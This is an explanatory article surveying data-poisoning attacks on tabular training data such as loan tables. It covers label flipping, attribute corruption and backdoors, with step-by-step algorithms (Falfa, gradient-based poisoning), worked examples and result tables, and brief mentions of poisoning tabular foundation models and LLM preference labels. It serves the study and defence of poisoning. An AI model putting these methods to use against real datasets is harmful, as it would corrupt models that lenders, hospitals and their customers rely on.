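# Data poisoning of tabular training sets: corrupted attributes, corrupted labels and how much corruption an attack needs

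## Training tables, attackers and the ways corruption is counted

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data, so that the ordinary training procedure produces a faulty model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, observes that most of the research since then concerns images. But lenders, hospitals and insurers keep much of their data in tables, and anyone who can alter such a table can influence any model trained on it.

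### A loan table, and how a model learns from it

For example, a lender might have a table of 10,000 past loans, with one loan per row. Twenty columns hold what the lender knew at the time of the application, such as income, loan amount, term, home ownership and state of residence. These columns are the attributes (many papers call them features). A cell is one attribute value in one row, so the table has 200,000 cells. One more column holds the label, repaid or defaulted, which the model should learn to predict.

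Researchers have poisoned copies of real tables like this one. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) ran some of their experiments on a file of 887,383 loans with 75 attributes from the online platform LendingClub. Their label was the interest rate, which is a number, whereas the lender here predicts one of two classes.

To fit a model, the lender picks a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is. A computer then searches for the parameters that make the average loss over all n rows as small as possible:

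L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the attribute values of row i, yᵢ for its label and f_θ(xᵢ) for the model's prediction. Many methods also penalize large parameters, but this doesn't affect what follows. Every row has the same weight in the average, 1/n, so changing any row can change which parameters are best.

The effect of one row is easiest to see in a model that ignores the attributes and predicts the same interest rate for everyone. If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the mean. If the 10,000 rates average 12% and someone types 1,200 in place of 12 in one row, the prediction for every borrower rises by (1,200 − 12)/10,000, or about 0.12 percentage points. If the lender's software rejects any rate above 40%, the same row can raise the mean by at most 0.0028 percentage points. A row's small weight therefore protects the model only when something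 also limits the values it can hold. For this reason, Jagielski and colleagues confine their attacker to the range that the training data already cover, and most comparable studies do something similar.

Tabular foundation models are trained in advance, mostly on synthetic tables, and skip the fitting step. They predict a new row directly from a set of labelled rows, called the context, which the user supplies at prediction time. Alparslan (2026) points out in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* that a poison row therefore takes effect at once, without a training run, and that the attacker can delete it afterwards.

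### Errors that nobody intended

Most wrong entries in a table are unintentional. Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020), who built the *Picket* tool for filtering corrupted tables, distinguish random, systematic and adversarial errors. Random errors do not depend on the data, as when a clerk mistypes a number. Systematic errors depend on values in the table and recur, as when one branch office enters monthly income in a column meant for yearly income. Adversarial errors are ones that someone introduces to mislead a model.

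Lenders have received data with systematic errors on a large scale. According to the CFPB (2025), the US regulator for consumer finance, the credit bureau Equifax sent lenders inaccurate credit scores and credit attributes because of a coding error. The CFPB explains that Equifax had introduced "test code" into a live scoring server. Any lender that stored those values and later trained on them would have had corrupted attributes even without an attacker.

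Some evidence suggests that missing values are usually systematic. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns and used the other attributes to predict which values were missing. In 91% of the columns, the predictions had an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. The result may not hold for wrong values.

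The same researchers then built a program that searches for the most damaging systematic pattern of errors a table could plausibly contain, such as repayment outcomes missing mainly for one demographic group. Systematic errors in around 5% of the data did far more harm than random ones, and an unlucky systematic error can resemble an attack quite closely. The three categories therefore describe where an error came from but are a poor guide to how much damage it does.

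### What the attacker wants

An indiscriminate attack is meant to make the model worse overall. A saboteur might want the lender to refuse good borrowers and accept bad ones until it gives up on the model. NIST classifies these as "availability" attacks, reasoning that a model nobody can rely on is effectively unavailable.

A targeted attack changes the predictions for chosen rows or a chosen group and leaves other predictions alone. For example, an applicant might want their own loan approved, or someone might want self-employed applicants in one county refused. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied attacks on groups in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, using a census table among other data. They judge an attack by the damage to the chosen group, which the attacker wants to be large, and the collateral damage to everyone else, which the attacker wants to be close to zero.

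In a backdoor attack, the model learns to give an output the attacker has chosen whenever a trigger appears. For example, a poisoned loan model might classify anyone who requests exactly $7,770 as a safe borrower. NIST notes that backdoors are the only poisoning attacks that require control over later inputs as well as the training data. This requirement is easy to meet for a loan model, because applicants fill in the form themselves.

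The attacker's goal also affects whether the lender can notice the attack. According to NIST, indiscriminate attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures because they have to lower those figures to succeed. A targeted attack on one borrower in 10,000 barely changes overall accuracy.

### What the attacker knows

Many experiments assume that the attacker knows nearly everything. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) assume an attacker who knows the clean training rows, the training procedure and even the test rows, though they acknowledge that real attackers may know less. This "white-box" assumption is meant to test defences against the worst case, so a success rate from this setting is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

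At the other extreme, Alparslan's attacker needs no knowledge of the model. The attacker needs only write access to the table and the attribute values of one future row, which are easy to know if the attacker is the applicant.

Papers use inconsistent terms for attackers with partial knowledge. NIST uses "black-box" for attackers with minimal knowledge or none. Jagielski and colleagues, in their 2018 work on regression, use it for an attacker who knows the attributes and the learning algorithm, lacks only the training rows and the fitted parameters, and collects a substitute data set. NIST would call that attacker "gray-box". Cinà and colleagues add that some attacks work only if the attacker knows beforehand exactly which rows the model should get wrong, a requirement many papers leave unstated.

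### What the attacker can reach

Attackers' access differs in whether they add new rows or overwrite existing ones, and in which part of a row they control.

Koh and colleagues write that adding rows can be "as easy as creating a new user account". At the lender, an attacker adds rows by applying for loans. The attacker can easily set the attributes this way, but labels are harder to control because they arrive only after the lender has paid out and waited. To add a row labeled "defaulted", the attacker must get a loan approved and then default on it.

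Overwriting needs write access. LendingClub employees used theirs to doctor loan applications in the company database and make them more appealing to investors, Connecticut Public (2016) reported. The company found altered application dates on 361 loans and hired an outside firm to audit about 673,000, of which as many as 99.99% showed no sign of tampering, according to Entrepreneur. The employees were trying to sell loans, not attack a model, but an attacker would need the same access to change attribute values.

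A debt-collection agency that reports which loans defaulted but never sees the application forms could plausibly control only the labels. An attack that corrupts only labels is called label flipping. Applicants who misstate their income while the lender records repayment control only the attributes, and researchers call this a clean-label attack. NIST gives a parallel example from computer security, in which attackers submit files they made to a shared threat database and antivirus software assigns the labels.

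Whoever manages the data can corrupt both attributes and labels. *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data (2026)* considers such insiders, who control either the real data set or the process that generates an artificial copy of it. A vendor who sells a lender complete loan histories could also corrupt both.

### Why results from images do not simply carry over

An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly in whichever direction helps the attack. A loan table mixes numbers with categories and sometimes short texts. An attacker can change an income slightly, from $41,000 to $41,300, but can only replace a category like "renter" with a different one, like "homeowner". Columns also have valid ranges, and a basic automatic check will reject a negative loan term.

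Then there are dependencies between columns. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year has a monthly instalment of about $332. An attacker who changes the rate to 6% and forgets the instalment, which should now be about $304, has left a contradiction that a one-line script can find. NIST describes the same difficulty in network security, where methods designed for continuous data produced records that could not occur in reality. (Those were attacks on the inputs of finished models, but the constraint applies equally to training rows.)

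Labels in tables also differ from labels in images in a way that favours the attacker, because a flipped label in a table may be no more conspicuous than an altered attribute. Suppose a homeowner with an income of $52,000 and a three-year loan is labelled "defaulted". Plenty of such people default, and only the payment records would show whether this one did. *SAGE (2026)*, a method for cleaning poisoned data, rests on the common view that clean-label attacks are harder to spot because an inspection would immediately expose a flipped label. An inspection would expose a photograph of a dog labelled "cat", but not necessarily a false label on this loan record.

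### Counting rows and counting cells

A poison row is one that the attacker has added or altered. The corrupted fraction is the number of poison rows divided by the total number of rows in the final table. Papers do not always count this way, which often causes confusion.

Suppose an attacker adds 300 rows to the 10,000 clean ones. The added rows equal 3% of the clean data, but the final table has 10,300 rows, so the corrupted fraction is 300/10,300, or about 2.9%. Koh and colleagues use the first count, so their "3% poisoned data" is a corrupted fraction of about 2.9%. Jagielski and colleagues (2018) convert a ratio α of poison rows to clean rows into a corrupted fraction of α/(1 + α).

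The gap hardly matters at 3%, but it grows quickly. Poison rows equal to 25% of the clean data make up 20% of the final table, and reaching 50% takes as many poison rows as clean ones. Many defences, including Picket, assume that fewer than half the rows are corrupted. Most experiments stay well below that limit. Jagielski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that corrupted fractions above 20% were rare in the earlier literature, since an attacker can seldom control more than a small share of the participants in, for example, a crowdsourcing project. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual ceiling at 30%.

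Overwriting 300 rows corrupts exactly 3% of the table, because the table stays at 10,000 rows. Unlike adding rows, overwriting also removes 300 correct ones, so 300 misleading terms replace 300 correct terms in the average loss. An attacker who can choose which rows to overwrite may exploit this, for instance by overwriting the rows of self-employed borrowers who repaid.

Alparslan also replaces rows, but chooses the rows to replace at random so that the attack does not systematically delete correct rows similar to the target. It replaces rows to keep their number fixed, because the models' internal calculations depend on how many rows the context holds. The contexts ranged from 432 to 2,400 rows, so the largest attack, five poison rows, makes up between 0.2% and 1.2% of the context.

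The cell fraction is the number of corrupted cells divided by all cells in the table. It can differ enormously from the corrupted fraction, as a few cases from the loan table show. (In an invented row, every cell counts as corrupted.)

| What the attacker does | Rows in final table | Corrupted fraction | Cell fraction | Correct rows left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 300 invented rows | 10,300 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 10,000 |
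| Overwrites 300 rows completely | 10,000 | 3% | 3% | 9,700 |
| Flips the label in 300 rows | 10,000 | 3% | 0% | 9,700 |
| Changes income in 300 rows | 10,000 | 3% | 0.15% | 9,700 |
| Changes one cell in every row | 10,000 | 100% | 5% | 0 |

Liu and colleagues use a third count, the share of corrupted cells within the corrupted rows only, which they set at 20%, 30% and 50%. Multiplying that share by the fraction of rows that are corrupted gives the cell fraction. For example, if 3% of the rows are corrupted, and 30% of the cells in those rows, the cell fraction is 0.9%. A reader who sees "30% corrupted cells" therefore needs to know whether that means 30% of all cells or only of those in corrupted rows. In the last line of the table, 95% of the cells are correct, but a method that relies on a majority of the rows being correct does not have that majority.

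## Attacks that change only labels

An attacker who can change only labels, and has just two to choose from, only has to decide which rows to corrupt. Suppose the debt-collection agency can misreport the outcome of up to 300 of the lender's 10,000 loans, changing "repaid" to "defaulted" or the reverse. For an indiscriminate attack, the agency needs to find the 300 flips that cause the lender's newly trained model to make the most mistakes.

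### The search for the worst flips

Let y stand for the correct labels, z for the labels the lender receives and m for the largest number of flips. The attacker's problem is to

maximise Error(θ(z)) over all z that differ from y in at most m rows,

where θ(z) minimises (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), zᵢ).

The error counts mistakes on correctly labelled rows. The last line is the lender's ordinary training, which the attacker must repeat to score each candidate z. There are far too many candidates to try them all. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, count about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip 10 labels in a table of 1,000 rows. For 300 flips among 10,000 loans, the number has more than 580 digits. The problem is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the table grows.

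Attackers therefore settle for a damaging set of flips rather than the most damaging one. A greedy search tries flipping each label separately, retrains the model each time, keeps the most damaging flip and repeats. Choosing 500 flips in 5,000 rows this way can still take 2.5 million training runs. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses a search of this kind.

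The early attacks targeted support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, the online edition of a 2015 journal article, revised two such attacks and added two more:

- ALFA, from 2012, looks for labels that a new model can fit well and the original model fits badly.
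- An attack from 2011 tries many partly random sets of flips. In its revised form, it keeps the set that rotates the boundary furthest. It favours rows that the original model classifies with confidence.
- The first new attack lets labels take values between the two classes, follows the gradient of the error and then rounds.
- The second grows clusters of flips that do more damage together. It was often the strongest of the four, but much slower.

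In one special case, ranking the labels by their contribution does find the minimum number of flips needed to change a prediction. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) considers heavily regularised SVMs, where a prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of the training labels and the weights do not depend on those labels. The attacker flips the label that contributes most to the prediction, then the next, until the sign changes. In most models, flipping a label also changes the weights, so this method fails.

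### A fast attack on tables

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, keep ALFA's objective but make the search cheaper. Their attack, Falfa, requires the training table and the type of model, but no test rows. If f is the model trained on correct labels and f′ the one trained on flipped labels, Falfa chooses z to

minimise ℓ(f′(X), z) − ℓ(f(X), z).

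Three simplifications make this tractable. The first uses the form of the loss. Many classifiers output a probability p for label 1, here "defaulted", and minimise cross-entropy, which is −log p for a row with label 1 and −log(1 − p) for a row with label 0. The part of the objective that depends on the labels then reduces to

Σ (αᵢ − βᵢ) · zᵢ, with βᵢ = log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) and αᵢ = log((1 − p′ᵢ)/p′ᵢ),

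where p comes from f and p′ from f′. Once both models are fixed, α and β are plain numbers and the expression is linear in the labels.

The second simplification concerns the budget, which involves the absolute difference |zᵢ − yᵢ|. A label of 0 can only go up and a label of 1 can only go down, so the sign of each difference is known beforehand and the absolute value can go. (The paper's pseudocode prints these signs the wrong way round, though its text has them right.) Finally, Falfa allows labels anywhere between 0 and 1. This is harmless because the standard algorithm returns a solution at a corner, where every label is exactly 0 or 1. What remains is a linear program, which off-the-shelf software solves quickly. The whole attack runs as follows:

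1. Train f on the correct labels and compute β.
2. Flip m labels at random.
3. Train f′ on the current labels and compute α.
4. Solve the linear program for a new set of at most m flips.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the labels stop changing.

For example, f might give a 10% probability of default to each of two borrowers who repaid. After the random flips, f′ gives them 40% and 12%. Flipping the first borrower's label lowers the sum by 1.79 and flipping the second's lowers it by 0.20, so the first is the better choice. In effect, the program picks the rows whose predictions have already moved furthest towards the wrong label, and the next round of training pushes the model further in the same direction.

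Chang and colleagues tested Falfa on ten public tables with 4 to 40 attributes, reducing those with more than two classes to two. They compared it with random flips, ALFA and PoisSVM, a 2012 attack that adds rows. The last four columns show how many percentage points each attack cut from test accuracy at a setting of 10%. For PoisSVM, that setting means 9.1% of the training set is corrupted, because the added rows make the set larger.

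| Dataset | Training rows | Clean accuracy (%) | Random | PoisSVM | ALFA | Falfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1,600 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| Australian | 552 | 81.9 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Banknote | 1,097 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 10.9 | 10.3 |
| Breastcancer | 455 | 95.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| CMC | 1,178 | 77.5 | −0.2 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| HTRU2 | 1,600 | 92.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
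| Phoneme | 1,600 | 85.6 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Ringnorm | 1,600 | 97.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Texture | 800 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Yeast | 713 | 65.8 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 10.4 | 2.3 |

Falfa removed 7.6 points on average, nearly the same as ALFA's 7.4, while PoisSVM removed 3.4. The comparison is imperfect because Falfa worked with neural networks and the two older attacks with SVMs. Falfa's main advantage is speed. On the CMC table it took 22 seconds, compared with 406 for ALFA and more than two hours for PoisSVM, although on Breastcancer it was only two seconds faster than ALFA.

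The experiments flipped up to 40% of the labels. Falfa and ALFA reliably lowered accuracy, but on Yeast, the hardest table, extra flips did little damage because the model's accuracy was already close to chance.

### Why random flips do less damage

Random flips removed only 1 point on average in the same experiments, about an eighth of the loss from Falfa. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, flipping a chosen 20% of the labels brought an SVM's error close to 50%, no better than guessing, while random flips barely reached 30%. Calzavara and colleagues also tried random flips but left out the results because the attack performed so poorly.

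The reason is that random flips hit both classes everywhere in the table. Take a group of similar borrowers, of whom a share q repaid. If each label flips with probability ε, the expected share with the label "repaid" becomes q′, where

q′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε) · (q − ½).

With ε = 10%, a group in which 80% repaid appears to have a repayment rate of 74%, and a group in which 60% repaid appears to have a rate of 58%. The majority shrinks but remains a majority as long as ε is below one half, a limit that also appears in the theory of learning under random label noise. In small groups, chance can still reverse the majority.

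An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can target one group and flip them all in the same direction. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 borrowers are self-employed, and 1,200 of them repaid. Flipping 451 of those 1,200 labels leaves 749 "repaid" and 751 "defaulted". A model that predicts the majority label for this group will now reject everyone in it, so corrupting 4.5% of the labels has reversed the prediction for 15% of borrowers. If the same 451 flips were spread at random across the table, about 68 would land in this group. About 54 of those would change "repaid" to "defaulted" and 14 would do the opposite, a net change of only 40.

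This cancellation protects the choice between two classes, but not the predicted probabilities. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, even borrowers who never default appear to default 10% of the time. A lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 8% could then refuse everybody.

### How a damaged table can look easy

Random flips contradict the pattern in the remaining labels, so accuracy on the training rows falls roughly in step with accuracy on correctly labeled test rows. This drop in training accuracy is a warning sign. Falfa's objective works against it by rewarding labels that the new model fits well. Chang and colleagues found that on difficult tables such as Yeast, training accuracy rose as the attack flipped more labels. They suggest that once test accuracy is close to chance, the attack can gain only by making the flipped labels easier to fit.

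For example, an attacker might choose a false rule, such as "borrowers with long loans repay", and flip the labels that contradict it. The table then follows the rule more closely than real borrowers do, and a model can learn the rule with high accuracy. The lender may conclude that repayment is easy to predict and that the data are clean.

Setting aside rows for testing doesn't help if the lender splits the table after the attack, because the test labels then follow the same false rule and the model scores well on them too. NIST's observation that indiscriminate attacks usually show up in performance figures therefore depends on having test rows with correct labels.

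### Later attacks

Falfa is designed for models that minimise cross-entropy by gradual adjustment. Decision trees, which are still among the most effective models for tables, instead split the rows by one attribute at a time. Calzavara and colleagues adapted the greedy search to decision trees in 2024. A single flip rarely changes the splits near the top of a tree, so their attack, Timber, retrains only a small branch. It finds the same flips as the plain greedy search, but on a table of spam emails it took about three hours instead of seven.

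Random forests combine the votes of many trees. Flipping 10% of the labels with Timber lowered their F1 score from 0.88 to 0.39 on one table, from 0.98 to 0.58 on another, and by 0.22 and 0.25 on the other two. The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the model's settings.

Studies disagree about which models best withstand label flips. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that on images of handwritten digits, random forests lost under 1 point of accuracy when up to 20% of labels were flipped, while logistic regression lost 7. But in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a random forest was less robust than an SVM. The ranking probably depends on the data and on how the attacker chooses which labels to flip.

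Other recent attacks have narrower goals and flip fewer labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of vehicle sounds, changing 48 labels (0.5% of the training set) from "truck" to "car" made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most 3 points.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced an attack called FLIP, which flips 3% of the labels in an image collection without altering any image. The trained model then assigned the attacker's class to 99.7% of the test images that came from one particular class and carried the trigger. We found no comparable result for tables. Researchers have also applied label flipping to newer kinds of model. *Attacking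 Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses it to lower the general accuracy of tabular foundation models, and *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) uses it on language models' preference labels.

### The fewest flips that change one prediction

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study how few labels an attacker has to change to alter a single prediction, for example to get one loan approved. They consider linear classifiers, which add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a threshold. The attacker can change only labels and knows that the model is linear, but not how the lender trains it.

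They define r as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier matches every label in the table and also gives the target row the wanted class. Equivalently, r is the fewest original labels that any linear classifier gets wrong while classifying the target as wanted. Computing r is NP-complete, so they bound it from above and below.

The lower bound comes from splitting the table into parts, solving each small problem exactly and adding up the results. The sum can't exceed r, because any solution for the whole table must also solve every part. The upper bound comes from adding more copies of the target row, with the wanted label, than there are rows in the table, and then training a classifier. These copies are used only to calculate the bound, though a real attacker who can add rows might submit them directly. If the classifier gives the target the wanted class, the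 number of original rows it gets wrong is an upper bound on r.

The researchers then flipped the labels that gave the upper bound, retrained the model and checked whether it assigned the target the wanted class. The table shows averages over all test rows. BOW and BERT are two ways of turning text into numerical attributes.

| Dataset | Training rows | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound, % of rows | Wanted class after retraining |
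|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter Recognition | 1,335 | 0.7 | 38 | 2.9 | 55% |
| Digits Recognition | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.8 | 17% |
| SST (BOW) | 6,920 | 1.0 | 1,758 | 25.4 | 99% |
| SST (BERT) | 6,920 | 0 | 1,142 | 16.5 | 97% |
| Emo (BOW) | 9,025 | 0 | 1,559 | 17.3 | 99% |
| Speech (BOW) | 9,632 | 0.5 | 1,072 | 11.1 | 61% |
| Speech (BERT) | 9,632 | 0.1 | 891 | 9.3 | 54% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 12.9 | 98% |
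| Loan | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 31.7 | 93% |
| Emo (BERT) | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 18.4 | 97% |
| Essays (BOW) | 11,678 | 0 | 496 | 4.2 | 21% |
| Essays (BERT) | 11,678 | 0 | 351 | 3.0 | 22% |
| Tweet (BOW) | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Tweet (BERT) | 18,000 | 0.3 | 3,795 | 21.1 | 99% |
| Census Income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 3.2 | 33% |

The bounds are mostly too far apart to estimate r closely. A lower bound near zero is unsurprising when the parts are small and there are many attributes, because a linear classifier can then fit almost any labels.

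A low upper bound doesn't guarantee that an attack with that few flips will succeed either. On the digits, 11 flips were enough for a suitable classifier to exist, but ordinary training produced the class the attacker wanted only 17% of the time. On the census table, adding random flips to the chosen ones lowered accuracy sharply without changing more targets.

More importantly, a high r doesn't make a prediction safe. If every linear classifier gets at least 3,000 loans wrong, then r is at least 3,000 for every applicant, including one so close to the threshold that a single flip would change the decision. An earlier method suggests how far r can exceed the number of flips needed. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, assume that the model and its loss are known. They estimate how much each flip would move one predicted probability, rank the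 rows by this effect and flip labels from the top until the prediction should change. When Gupta and colleagues ran this method on the loan table, it found a set of labels to flip for 60% of the applicants, averaging 42 flips, and retraining produced the wanted class in 46% of cases. Those may have been the easier applicants, but 42 is still far below 3,548.

### Using the minimum to contest a decision

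The same calculation can help someone who suspects a model's decision about them was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from recourse. An applicant who contests a decision looks for evidence that it is wrong, whereas one who seeks recourse accepts the decision and finds out what to change, for example by paying off a credit card.

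Suppose a refused applicant learns that the model would have approved the application if three particular loans in the training set had been labelled "repaid" instead of "defaulted". The lender can then check three payment records instead of 10,000, correct any wrong labels, retrain the model and reconsider the application. If all three labels are right, the small number shows only that the decision was fragile. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) had proposed a similar use for the smallest set of rows whose removal would change a prediction, in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*.

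Experiments with planted errors suggest that such a search can find corrupted rows. Yang, Xu and Yu corrupted 1,000 of 9,632 labels in a collection of online posts, then examined harmless posts that the model classified as hate speech. In two examples they show, correcting a single planted error would have reversed the classification. In a second test, they gave loan applicants an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and relabeled 90% of the creditworthy applicants with tag X as "default". For misclassified applicants with tag X, 60% of the rows in the sets the search returned were corrupted, compared with 23% for tag Y.

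The method is useful only if the set is small enough to check, and nobody will review 3,548 loan records for one appeal. The applicant would also need the lender's cooperation, because the search requires access to the training table.

### When the label is a number

If the lender predicts an interest rate instead of a class, the attacker also chooses how far to move each label. For example, a rate of 12% can become 13% or 40%. In ordinary linear regression, and in the kernel regression that Mohgaonkar and colleagues analyse, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the attributes. Moving label i by δ therefore moves the prediction by wᵢ · δ, where wᵢ is that label's weight. An attacker who can change only a limited number of rows picks those with the largest weights for the target and shifts their labels as far as the lender's checks allow.

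The attacker can also choose between a few large shifts and many small ones. The simplest model predicts the mean rate for everyone, so raising its prediction by one percentage point takes shifts that add up to 10,000 points. The attacker can raise 358 labels (3.6% of the rows) from 12% to the 40% limit, which is conspicuous, or raise all 10,000 labels by one point, which few people would notice. Random numerical errors cancel out much as random flips do, provided they are too high as often as they are too low.

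There is little experimental evidence on attacks that change only numerical labels. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, mentions altered target values mainly as a way to strengthen attacks that also change attributes. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses poison rows whose attributes have an ordinary size but whose labels are off by an amount the attacker chooses. Checking only the size of the attribute values would not catch such rows.

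## Attacks that change attribute values, alone or with labels

Controlling attribute values as well as labels gives an attacker far more options than the finite set of possible label flips. An invented loan with 20 attributes, for example, can combine incomes, terms and amounts in almost any way, and each combination affects the trained model slightly differently. For many models, though, the attacker can calculate which small change to a value would do the most harm, make that change and repeat.

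### A problem on two levels

Let D be the clean table and P the set of poison rows. The attacker's problem is to

maximise W(θ(P)) over all permitted P,

where θ(P) minimises the average loss over D and P together.

W is the model's error on rows that the attacker has not touched. Jagielski and colleagues use this form in their 2018 work on regression. As in the search for label flips, the attacker's choice depends on the lender's trained model, so researchers call this a bilevel (two-level) problem. For a targeted attack, the attacker measures W only on the rows whose predictions they want to change. An attacker who lacks the training table uses a substitute table in place of D.

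To improve a poison row, the attacker needs to know how W responds to a small change in one of its values, x. By the chain rule,

dW/dx = (dW/dθ) · (dθ/dx).

The first factor is easy, because it only says how the error depends on the model's parameters. The second says how the parameters move when the lender refits the model on the altered table. The attacker could find out by retraining after every tiny change, but this would be very slow. There is a shortcut for models such as linear regression. At the best-fitting parameters, the slope of the training loss L is zero in every direction. The refitted model must meet the same condition, so the parameters have to move by exactly the amount that brings the slope back to zero:

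dθ/dx = −(∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹ · (∂²L/∂x∂θ).

The last factor measures how far the change in x upsets the balance. The inverse converts this into a movement of the parameters, which is small if the other rows hold them firmly in place. The whole attack then runs as follows:

1. Copy some rows from the table and give them wrong labels.
2. Fit the model on the clean and poison rows together.
3. Take one poison row and move its attribute values in the direction that raises W.
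4. If a value has left its valid range, set it to the nearest limit. This step is the projection.
5. Refit the model, go on to the next poison row, and continue until W stops rising.

Projection keeps each column within its own limits but can leave columns such as the interest rate and the instalment inconsistent with one another.

### One row against a hundred

Suppose a model predicts y from a single attribute x with a line through the origin, y = w·x. Least squares gives the slope w = Σxy / Σx². If the clean table has 100 rows, each with x = 1 or x = −1 and y = x, both sums are 100, so the slope is 1 and every prediction is correct.

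Now the attacker adds one row with x = 10 and y = −10. It contributes −100 to the first sum and +100 to the second, so the slope becomes 0/200 = 0. The model predicts 0 for every input, although only 1% of the table is corrupt.

The poison row has a large effect because of its leverage, which is how strongly its attribute values let it influence the fitted model. In this model, a row's leverage is its share of Σx², which is 50% for the poison row and 0.5% for each clean row.

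A range check limits leverage. If the lender rejects any value of x or y beyond 2, each added row can subtract at most 4 from the first sum, and the attacker needs 25 rows, or 20% of the final table, to bring the slope to 0. With a limit of 1, the attacker needs 100 rows, or 50%. A poison row then looks just like a clean row with a flipped label, so controlling the attribute doesn't help the attacker.

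The check works only as well as it fits the clean data. If most applicants earn between $20,000 and $150,000 but the lender has to accept a genuine income of $3 million, the attacker can enter $3 million too. Rescaling the column to run from 0 to 1, as most of these studies do, doesn't help, because ordinary incomes end up below 0.05 and the attacker can still put the poison rows at 1. Rare categories can have high leverage as well. If only five borrowers come from one state, the model learns that state's effect from five rows, and five invented borrowers from that state with the opposite outcomes can cancel it without using any unusual values.

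In the same example, an attacker who fixes the poison row's label at −10 and starts it at x = 1 gets a refitted slope of 0.89. The gradient formula gives a change in slope of about −0.12 for each unit of x. This predicts a slope of 0.77 at x = 2, which refitting the model confirms. Further steps lower the slope to 0 at x = 10 and to about −0.21 at x = 24. Beyond that, the damage shrinks because a nearly flat line can pass close to a distant row whose label is only −10.

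### Support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) introduced this kind of attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. An SVM's boundary depends only on the rows that lie on the margin or on the wrong side of it. The formula their method uses to refit the SVM is valid only while that set of rows stays the same, so the method moves the poison row in many tiny steps. If the poison row moves to the correct side of the boundary and beyond the margin, it no longer influences the boundary and the search stalls.

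They tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, treating each of the 784 pixels as an attribute. The model trained on 100 images to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1. The attacker added a copy of one image with the wrong label, then adjusted its pixels. In the runs they show, this image (a corrupted fraction of 1%) raised the error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The wrong label alone raised the error much less. The adjustments straightened the foot of a 7 labelled "1", making it look more like a 1.

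They also ran the attack on artificial data with two attributes. With a linear SVM, the error kept growing as the poison row moved outwards, so the row ended up in a corner of the permitted box. With an SVM whose boundary can curve, the search found its maximum error inside the box.

These figures probably overstate the danger to ordinary tables. With 784 attributes and only 100 rows, the clean data do little to constrain the boundary in many directions, so one poisoned row can turn it. The same attack, called PoisSVM in the earlier comparison, did much less damage on average across those ten tables, which had far fewer attributes and more rows.

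### Corrupting the choice of attributes

Some training methods also select which attributes the model uses. LASSO, a form of linear regression, penalises the absolute size of each weight, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and drops those attributes. Ridge regression penalises squared weights and tends to keep all the attributes, while the elastic net combines the two penalties. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) describes attacks on all three.

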